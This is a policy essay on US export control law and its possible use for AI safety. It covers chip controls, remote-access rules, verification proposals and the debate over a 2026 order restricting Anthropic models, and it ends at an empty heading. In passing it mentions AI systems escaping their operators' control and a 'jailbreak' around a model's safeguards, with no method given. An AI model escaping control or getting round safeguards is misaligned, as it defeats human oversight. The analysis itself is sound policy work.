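# Using US export control law for AI safety

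## How US export control law works

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send, sell or disclose across a national border. The United States runs separate systems for weapons, for dealings with sanctioned countries and persons, and for commercial products that also have military uses. Advanced AI chips fall under the third system. Since October 2022 the government has restricted their sale to China under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that the Commerce Department writes under the Act.

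Congress wrote ECRA to serve national security and foreign policy. The statute also gives the executive branch a good deal of power over the chips, software and know-how that AI developers depend on, and some analysts think the government could use that power to make AI safer. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued during the Biden administration that existing controls could address some of the dangers people feared from AI. Whether that is right depends on the details of how the controls work.

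### Who holds the authority

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the office that audits the executive branch for Congress, describes who has authority over export controls. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorizes the President to control exports and certain high-risk activities of Americans, and directs the President to act mainly through the Commerce Department. Under section 4813 of title 50 of the US Code, the department can keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. Section 4819 covers violations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out this work.

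The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers "dual-use" items, meaning those that have civilian uses and also military, terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. Separately, the State Department licenses weapons under the Arms Export Control Act, and the Treasury Department runs sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

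The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that decided what went into it. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to AI chips, and its press release (BIS 2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### What the regulations reach

An exporter first determines whether the EAR apply. The regulations govern "items", meaning goods, software and technology, where "technology" is information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, covers everything located in the United States, including goods in transit between two foreign countries, and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers some foreign-made goods. One test is whether controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of a product's value for most destinations, or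 more than 10 percent for a handful of sanctioned ones. For some sensitive products, any amount is enough. Another test, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, depends on whether foreign factories used specified US technology or equipment.

For AI, the most important exclusion from the EAR covers published information and software. Except for some encryption code, a program that a developer posts for anyone to download is no longer subject to the regulations. Results of fundamental research and material taught in catalogue courses are also exempt. The EAR regulate little domestic conduct, and CSET lists activity that occurs wholly within the United States and involves no foreign person among the things the controls cannot reach.

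If the item is covered, the next question is whether it has undergone a regulated transaction. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so chips can undergo one without leaving their warehouse.

A *deemed export* takes place entirely within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, or explains it aloud, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose. The definition covers source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Because of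 the deemed export rule, export law can affect who works in a laboratory as well as what leaves it.

### When a license becomes necessary

Under BIS's *Part 736*, people may deal in covered items without a license unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the parties are doing, such as financing a weapons project. In practice, a license requirement can arise from the item and its destination or from the user and the use.

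The item route depends on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for hardware, D for software, E for technology). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Items that the EAR cover but the list omits are labeled EAR99 and usually don't need a license to export. BIS can also put a new item in a temporary series while it decides on a permanent entry, which matters if an AI capability appears suddenly. For what ECRA calls emerging and foundational technologies, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the US, and whether a control would slow its spread.

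For chips, the entry depends on a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total; neural networks consist largely of such steps. MacTOPS is the number of them, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two pieces of arithmetic. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, can do about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, or about 16,000. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many steps, and the answer comes out the same. (The calculation ignores the extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros.)

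A chip falls under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful chips, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also qualify if it has enough performance per unit of area, which stops designers from avoiding the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

TPP is a rate, like horsepower, and does not measure the total computation used in a training run. Running 750 H100s at their theoretical peak for 100 days would yield roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and running them for a year would yield more than three times as many, with the same TPP. A rule that uses TPP to limit training runs therefore also needs to specify a time period.

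Controls based on users and uses apply even to products that are not on the Commerce Control List. Since the early 1990s, CSET explains, "catch-all" controls have barred exports of any covered item, however ordinary, that the exporter knows will help someone make nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. BIS has since added others, and the same part of the EAR now includes certain military-intelligence, supercomputer and chip-manufacturing uses. The Entity List works by user, naming foreign parties to whom exports of specified items need a license.

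Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. Under EAR guidance, exporters should resolve any "red flags", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business, before they ship.

The law also bars US citizens and companies from supporting the development of these weapons anywhere in the world, even when every item involved is foreign or freely published. CSET gives the example of an American who uses an AI model to help develop a biological weapon, which is illegal wherever the model came from.

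BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by informing it that a transaction could involve a prohibited use or user. Practitioners call this notice an *is-informed letter*, though CSET notes that BIS may give it orally. The company then needs a license even for a product that anyone else could ship freely. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed to its investors that the government had imposed such a requirement, effective immediately, on sales of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The general rules followed in October. These letters are attractive in an emergency because they are fast and private, but they also mean that one firm may be under a restriction that its competitors do not share and the public cannot read.

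### How the government answers an application

Exporters apply for licenses under BIS's *Part 748*, which also lets them ask for a formal classification of a product or an advisory opinion. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review license applications alongside Commerce.

The regulations state in advance how reviewers will approach each kind of license application. Under a *presumption of denial*, reviewers refuse the license unless the applicant gives them good reason to grant it, while under a *presumption of approval* they grant it unless they have a reason to refuse. *Case-by-case review* has neither presumption. These policies can matter more than the license requirement itself. In October 2022, BIS set a presumption of denial for most advanced chips bound for China. In January 2026, it moved Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to case-by-case review,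 which improved the chance of getting a license but kept the requirement to have one.

A *license exception* is a provision in the regulations that lets anyone who meets its terms export without applying for a license. Exceptions mostly lift controls based on the item and its destination. They generally do not lift controls based on the end user or end use, and none lifts a denial order, by which BIS bars a named person from export transactions. The government can attach conditions to a license, and breaking one is itself a violation.

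Section 4819 of ECRA sets the penalties. Willful violations carry criminal fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties run to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Civil liability generally does not require proof of intent. BIS can also revoke licenses and take away a company's right to export, which may be a worse threat than the fine for a chipmaker with customers worldwide. Commerce investigates violations, and federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases.

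### One shipment, from Texas to Malaysia

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells servers containing 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian company that runs a data center near Singapore.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all items in the United States. Sending servers from Texas to Malaysia is an export subject to the EAR, even if a foundry in Taiwan made their chips.

*Classification.* The chips meet the threshold in 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090.

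*Destination.* BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS judged that these countries present an unusual risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) places this requirement among the "regional stability" controls in section 742.6 of the EAR. The Texas company therefore needs a license. It would not need one under this requirement if the buyer were a subsidiary of a US company and the exporter filed certain reports. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement with preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

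*End user and end use.* The company checks the buyer against the Entity List and then has to ask who will use the machines. The new section 744.24 requires a license for shipments anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the section in detail. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

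If the Malaysian operator plans to rent 800 of its chips to a Chinese firm, the total is about 12.7 million and the new control applies. At 700 chips, the total is about 11.1 million and the new control does not apply unless the operator links the site to others and pools their capacity. An older provision, section 744.23, could still apply. BIS now maintains that it has always covered data centers where such a firm is the primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing power. Renting out 700 chips would give the Chinese firm 70 percent if the operator's chips are the only ones in the building. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. At 400 chips neither control applies, but the control based on the Malaysian destination still does.

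Under the end-use control, the exporter must get information about how the data center checks its own customers. If the operator refuses to supply it, Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter has knowledge of the prohibited use. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, the refusal stops the exporter from shipping the servers out of Texas.

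The November rule removed several license exceptions for AI chips and kept one for manufacturing, which does not cover chips for data centers. A company that cannot use an exception applies for a license. Reviewers follow the policy stated for that item and destination, and BIS refuses the license or grants it, possibly with conditions.

The exporter documents the sale and clears the goods through customs, but the servers remain subject to US export controls after delivery. If the Malaysian company sends them on to Thailand, that is a reexport. If it leaves them where they are but starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, that change of use also needs authorization, even if the owner had no part in the original sale.

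Before the November rule, export controls mostly did not apply to renting out such machines. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, notes that BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

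The Malaysian example works because chips are physical objects. Few companies make the best ones, they have to be shipped, customs officers can count them, and they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. None of this is true of software. It can be copied almost for free, and once published it is permanently outside the EAR. Sharing only the compiled form of a program does not count as a deemed export. Model weights, the learned numbers that together with a model's design make up a working AI system, are also files, though very large ones, and share most of these traits. BIS created a control for the weights of the most advanced models, ECCN 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but it never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so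 few. She is not much more hopeful about hardware controls, where she finds only limited benefits. The government adopted the November rule because Chinese firms could rent abroad the chips they could not buy, which is evidence that hardware controls leak. Still, they are much easier to enforce than software controls because they apply to physical goods.

### What safety would ask of this law

AI safety includes preventing hostile use, such as a foreign military using a model to design weapons, and export law has dealt with dangers of that kind for decades. It also includes preventing accidents and the loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend and the operators cannot stop them. These may happen without an enemy, a foreign buyer or anything crossing a border.

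People who want to use export law to reduce these dangers have four aims. The first is to cap computing power worldwide, so that no company or country can train systems beyond a certain scale. The second is to stop the release of a particular model that its developer or the government judges dangerous. The third is to use licenses to obtain information about advanced models and to have them tested before wider use. The fourth is to carry out an international agreement on AI, if the United States reaches one. That would require domestic law, and ECRA is an obvious candidate.

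## The view that existing export law can already serve safety

Some lawyers and AI policy researchers think the government could start on these aims now, under existing law. The most careful assessment comes from Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, who do not think existing law is enough. Their paper, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, examines how far the executive branch could get without new legislation toward a regime they call "AI Oversight". Under this regime, the government would track and license both the hardware for the most advanced ("frontier") models and the creation of those models, and would license their release.

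### The Institute for Law & AI's ranking

Their short answer is "no". A full regime would almost certainly need a new statute, and they think the executive should hardly ever create a licensing program of that size without Congress. In their long answer, they survey existing powers from most to least useful, deliberately including some long shots.

Export controls come second in the survey, after the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. But the EAR get the survey's best rating for likelihood of use, as already in use and "likely to be used further".

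Bullock and colleagues say the EAR already provides for licensing AI hardware, at least for export. They think BIS could in theory license the creation and release of models too, and they give two examples. BIS might conclude that a model would help terrorists make biological weapons and forbid its developer to release it. Or BIS might put dangerous model weights on the Commerce Control List and require a license to post them online. BIS went part of the way toward the second with the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights but covered only closed models.

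Both cases run into the exclusion for published software and, behind it, the First Amendment. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software. They held that source code can be protected expression and that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Bullock and colleagues think the government may have a better argument for restricting weights, because weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them, but they call the law uncertain. BIS can usually list software that a company keeps to itself without provoking a serious constitutional objection, so the EAR can control a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers more easily than one that anybody can download.

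### Help with weapons

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing for CSET in July 2023, offered a way around part of this problem. The rule against Americans supporting weapons programs restricts what a person does, not what anyone publishes, so they argue that it raises no prior-restraint problem even when the AI model is open source. The rule defines "support" broadly, to include making a shipment easier or performing any service that may assist the weapons project.

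The catch-all controls on items apply to foreign companies. If a foreign company plans to pass a US-origin model to a buyer abroad, and BIS suspects that the buyer will use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company that it now needs a license. Weinstein and Wolf expect that BIS would refuse the license.

They also point to a precedent for using these powers beyond weapons in the narrow sense. In October 2022 BIS used its authority over activities that "could involve" a weapons use to restrict Americans' support for advanced chip production in China. Two months later Congress extended BIS's authority over Americans to cover support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service".

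BIS has since applied the catch-all controls to AI training. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns chip sellers, cloud providers and American contractors that they may need a license when chips will train a model for a company based in China or another Group D:5 country. The requirement depends on whether they know that the model will serve a military-intelligence use or a weapon of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, thought this policy could be broader than the restrictions on model weights that BIS was dropping at the time. The policy put cloud providers on notice about such customers, which may let BIS treat the providers as having had the required knowledge.

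These arguments make a good case that existing law covers deliberate misuse, but a much weaker one that it covers accidents. Weinstein and Wolf limit their conclusion to "more traditional national security realms", and the weapons controls require either knowledge of a prohibited use or notice from BIS. Losing control of a model would not by itself violate those controls if no weapons project were involved.

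### The argument in steps

The wider case for using export law has six premises. After each one stands the title of the later section that tests it.

1. The statute is broad enough to cover AI chips, software and know-how, and the dangers that worry safety researchers count as threats to national security or foreign policy. (*Whether the statute's purposes include safety* and, for models that people use over a network, *Whether using an AI model counts as an export*.)
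2. The law is in force and has no expiry date. (*Whether a statutory basis lasts longer than an executive order*.)
3. BIS can act quickly. (*Whether the Commerce Department can run a safety regime*.)
4. The rules bind foreign companies. (*How far US rules bind companies in other countries*.)
5. An agency that licenses and investigates already exists. (Also *Whether the Commerce Department can run a safety regime*.)
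6. The chip controls have produced definitions, reporting duties and duties on suppliers that a safety regime could reuse. (*Whether export licenses can cap computing power*.)

If these hold, the government can pursue at least some safety aims without a new statute.

Cremean writes that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively. She counts AI software as both "emerging", because it is developing fast, and "foundational", because other fields build on it, so section 4817 of the Act covers it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce relied partly on that section in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case, as an export attorney sees it, that the controls have always applied to intangible technology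 and that a frontier model is a clear example of a dual-use capability.

Cremean also expects courts to accept this use of the law. She counts one challenge to ECRA's application, which FedEx brought after the government fined it for carrying packages that contained restricted items. FedEx argued that it could not police the contents of every package. It lost in the trial court and on appeal because the judges asked only whether the rules were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. That standard is easy to meet, and it would help BIS defend a safety measure that it could describe as national security. But none of the decisions Cremean discusses concerned an AI model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the authority looks broad enough for AI at first glance but is unsettled.

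The law is already in force, which matters because Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI. Cremean notes that Congress let earlier export control acts lapse but gave ECRA no expiry date. By contrast, the Defense Production Act, the Institute's first choice, was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes oversight of frontier AI as increasingly coming from existing legal authorities and informal coordination. One of its examples is that the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Since that was a request, it is better evidence of the government's influence over developers than of what any statute allows.

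The evidence that existing export law can work quickly is stronger. After the chip rules of October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to fall below the limits and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait before the new rule took effect. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Commerce can act even faster by sending letters to single companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips, often ahead of public restrictions.

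In the Anthropic case, a letter led the company to withdraw two models worldwide within hours, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the action needed no interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, finds the legal framework for that order "facially plausible". But he does not favor governing this way, and if Washington is going to switch models on and off, he wants Congress to set standards and a defined process first.

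US export rules also apply to chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that foreign resellers are liable under the EAR because "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually extradition. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List without finding a violation, and in a 2025 policy statement it threatened to do this to companies that train models for certain Chinese customers. For some listed companies, including the Chinese AI chip firm Cambricon, the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the restriction to foreign-made goods with no US content.

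Avellar and Grunewald designed their proposals to fit BIS's existing regulatory framework, but they do not think the agency has enough resources. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and they expect even that to be too little.

### What the chip controls leave behind

Researchers who want an international agreement on AI tend to rely on the last premise, because it holds even if BIS never intends to pursue safety. The US government wrote the chip controls to slow China down, but it had to settle questions that any limit on computing power would raise, such as which chips count, how to add up the chips in a building, what a seller must ask a buyer, and who is responsible after a resale. Total processing performance is one of its answers, and the November 2026 rule added another by setting a threshold for the combined computing power that a data center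 provides to certain customers. Computing power is calculated the same way regardless of who owns the chips.

Existing law also imposes some reporting duties. Data centers that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* argues that a modern system could build on the AI Diffusion Rule's compute thresholds and reporting requirements. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, however, Kessler told BIS not to enforce that rule, so its design did not become a working system. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion and to build security features into advanced chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic location checks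 among the possible features.

Avellar and Grunewald make the most concrete case for using existing export law. They describe ten ways to check where chips are, who has them and what they are for, most of which BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place within about a year. In one, a trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. They rate this method highly effective and not invasive, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test such methods on a narrow problem before an international agreement has to rely on them.

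Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would build on existing export controls. Only countries whose AI regulation met standards certified by an international agency could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry and a unique ID for each chip, add chain-of-custody records and random audits, then add features in the chips themselves, and finally help the agency monitor compliance. Belfield thinks chips are better suited to this approach than nuclear goods because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if AI progress stopped depending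 on ever more computing power.

Other proposals also build on export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a shared list of restricted countries. Chip exports to those countries would need a license from an international authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats export controls as one of the few tools that could prevent a dangerous accumulation of chips, because they operate at the border.

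These plans need more than the present controls can supply. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do so. A 2026 indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald recount, illustrates the difficulty. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

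*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) has a different weakness. It predicts that an international system will grow out of verification equipment that would already be in most data centers in "tier 2" countries, apparently the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that rule, the operators of those data centers have less reason to install it.

The test for allowing exports would also have to change. At present it depends mostly on where a customer is based and whether it has military ties, whereas under Belfield's agreement it would depend on whether a country regulates AI safely. Under the present controls, excellent safety practices do not help a Chinese laboratory get chips, and an American laboratory with poor practices can buy as many as it can afford.

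*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an undated blog post, argues that this does not disqualify the present controls, because fewer holders of powerful AI means less existential risk, whatever the motives for the restriction. The post acknowledges that people who agree on this may still disagree about who the holders should be, and that Chinese researchers have no reason to assume the answer is the United States. As a compromise, it suggests that the United States restrict all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous workloads. The November 2026 rule instead restricted that access as well.

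## The view that export law is the wrong tool for safety

Most of the published criticism of using export law for AI safety dates from June 2026, after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Some critics oppose any use of export law for this purpose, while others object only to how the department used it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made both complaints on X, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot use, a problem that redrafting could fix. But he also raised an objection that redrafting could not fix, writing that the export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" or to punish companies that the White House considers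 irresponsible. If the administration fears dangerous models, he argued, it should work with Congress on laws to govern them.

The government's formal answer is that it was addressing a foreign threat, not banning an unsafe product. According to Reuters (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, a danger the EAR do cover. But an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted because another company claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards a developer builds into a model. Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. A worry about hackers can at least be restated as a worry about foreign spies, but it is hard to see how anyone could do the same with a worry that a model will escape its own operators' control, with no foreign user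 involved.

### Rule by private letter

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases its objection on three principles of the rule of law. People should be able to find out what rules bind them, the rules should exist before the conduct they apply to, and officials should act only where they have clear authority. Cato points out that in June the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not from the government. AI companies had not been planning for such an order, because only a few scholars had suggested using export law to cut off access to a model. The government had not explained why rules written for separate transfers between known parties should cover a service that answers anonymous users worldwide.

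Cato adds that the law should treat like cases alike, so if dangerous cyber skills justified the order, other companies with similar models should have received letters too. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to send any. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

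Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to show to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

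Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the missing standard matters. A government using an incremental-risk test would restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something the adversary could not already do with other tools. With a capability test, the government could restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Suppose a new model can find security flaws in code, and five models already on the market can do it equally well. The government would leave the new model alone under the incremental-risk test but could restrict all six under the capability test.

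Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks there is a serious argument for each test. The argument for the incremental test is that restricting something available everywhere hurts American companies and their allies a good deal and denies a determined adversary very little. The argument for the capability test is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is truly new may act too late. He expects agencies to drift toward the capability test because it is easier to run. The incremental test requires up-to-date knowledge of what every other model in the world can do, and he doubts that the agencies have it.

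The June order fits neither test well. Under the incremental test, Anthropic would not have received the order if its account of the jailbreak was right. The capability test, applied evenly, would have led to more than one letter. Some fact specific to Anthropic could explain why only it received one. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

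Officials reply that they had little time and had tried persuasion first. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a senior White House official told Politico export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the order was a step toward objective standards for the whole government. Just Security adds, in the department's favor, that one-off private letters may be all Commerce has unless the government adopts wider safety rules. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming that a court would reject the order. In March some lawyers predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the two sides were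 still fighting over it in court in June.

Urgency is a fair defense of sending one letter in private, but a weaker defense of what followed. S&P Global reported that in July Kessler still pointed to the president's June executive order as the current framework, which only invites developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Rep. Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. So the voluntary scheme depends partly on the threat of another letter, under criteria that developers cannot read. R Street notes that the same executive order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of frontier models.

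Most of these critics accept that a government may sometimes stop a model. Hoefer expects that some capabilities will warrant serious restriction, and Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. AI Village, a community of security researchers, opposed the order in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) but accepted that states have a right to regulate their companies. A published threshold for models, like the ones BIS already publishes for chips, would remove much of Cato's complaint, and the complaint does not rule out issuing that threshold under export law.

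R Street goes further, arguing that the order has become a standing tool that this administration or any later one could use against any company it finds inconvenient, without having to show actual harm. Better criteria from one administration would not solve this problem, because the next could drop them and go back to private letters.

### Software without chokepoints

R Street's main objection is the practical one that "export controls can only function where physical chokepoints exist." Officials can trace a shipment of chips by serial number and inspect the site, but they can't do this for a model that people use over the internet. Customers sign up with an email address without giving their nationality, and they can hide their location with a commercial VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Nothing in the June order stopped an American from putting questions to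 the model and forwarding the answers abroad. Because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, blocking foreign connections would not have been enough to comply, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, argues in Tech Policy Press that access to a model on someone else's servers may be even harder to regulate than transfers of software. To control access, a government has to rely on the AI company to watch its users, guess at their intentions and step in when something looks wrong. Reddie points out that these companies' commercial interests may not match the public's.

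The best reply to this view is that the June order took effect quickly. As long as the weights sit only on servers that one company controls, that company is a tighter chokepoint than any port. If the aim is to stop a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, shutting off the whole service is the intended result. R Street is right that Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, but that aim does not require separating them.

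Tech Policy Press reported that Commerce also partly reopened access two weeks after the first letter, when Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees. Anthropic can check a short list of approved customers much more easily than it can check the nationality of everyone who signs up. This suggests that the technology does not allow export law's usual approach of letting most of the public in and keeping certain foreigners out.

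None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, and R Street's objection applies in full to such models. For chips, the objection does not hold, and if anything it supports the researchers who would rather limit computing power than software. However, the alleged use of dummy servers to fool inspectors in the Super Micro case suggests that site visits catch less than R Street implies.

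### One tool for many purposes

National security specialists worry about what happens to export controls when a government uses them for too many purposes. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an October 2025 essay republished in part by CNAS, a Washington defense policy think tank, describes how their use widened over several administrations. The first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List for diverting US technology to Iran. The stated reason later became the risk that Chinese intelligence would plant back doors in Huawei's networks, and the controls grew until they damaged the company's business worldwide. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Biden administration used export controls to keep designer clothes and handbags from Russian elites, which is normally the role of sanctions. Its AI Diffusion Rule aimed to keep the leading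 AI capabilities in the United States, an industrial policy goal.

In 2025 the Trump administration used some controls as leverage in trade talks with China. It also agreed to license certain Nvidia and AMD chips for sale in China if the companies paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. The essay notes that the Constitution bans taxes on exports and that ECRA bars fees for processing license applications.

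According to the essay, this makes the security purpose harder to believe. Allies in Europe and Asia already suspected that some American controls protected American business. They will be slower to adopt matching controls if they think Washington may bargain its own away. Foreign buyers may hesitate to depend on US technology, and China now has reason to press for further concessions.

The essay is about trade, not AI safety, but its argument applies because safety would be one more purpose for export controls. It applies most strongly to a worldwide limit on computing power, which other countries would have to help enforce, including the Netherlands and Japan, which worked with the United States on controls over chipmaking equipment. The June order did not reassure allies. Gizmodo reported that President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. By the end of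 the month, Commerce had lifted the restrictions altogether. Chatham House, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), judged that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance.

The essay partly answers this objection, since it does not ask the government to return to a single purpose for export controls. It recommends that the administration state which controls it will never negotiate over, drop old controls on items that are now easy to buy elsewhere, and get Congress to amend the Act if it wants to charge fees. The essay also counts human rights among the established reasons for export controls, because the United States has long blocked sales of tools for surveillance and repression. Export law was therefore never only about military rivalry, and a safety control that the government refused to trade away would follow the essay's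 advice.

Supporters of chip controls can also use the argument in *Export Controls Are AI Safety* that the government's motives do not matter. But a control lowers risk only while it stays in place, and a government that values it as leverage has a reason to give it up.

### Industry's case against wider controls

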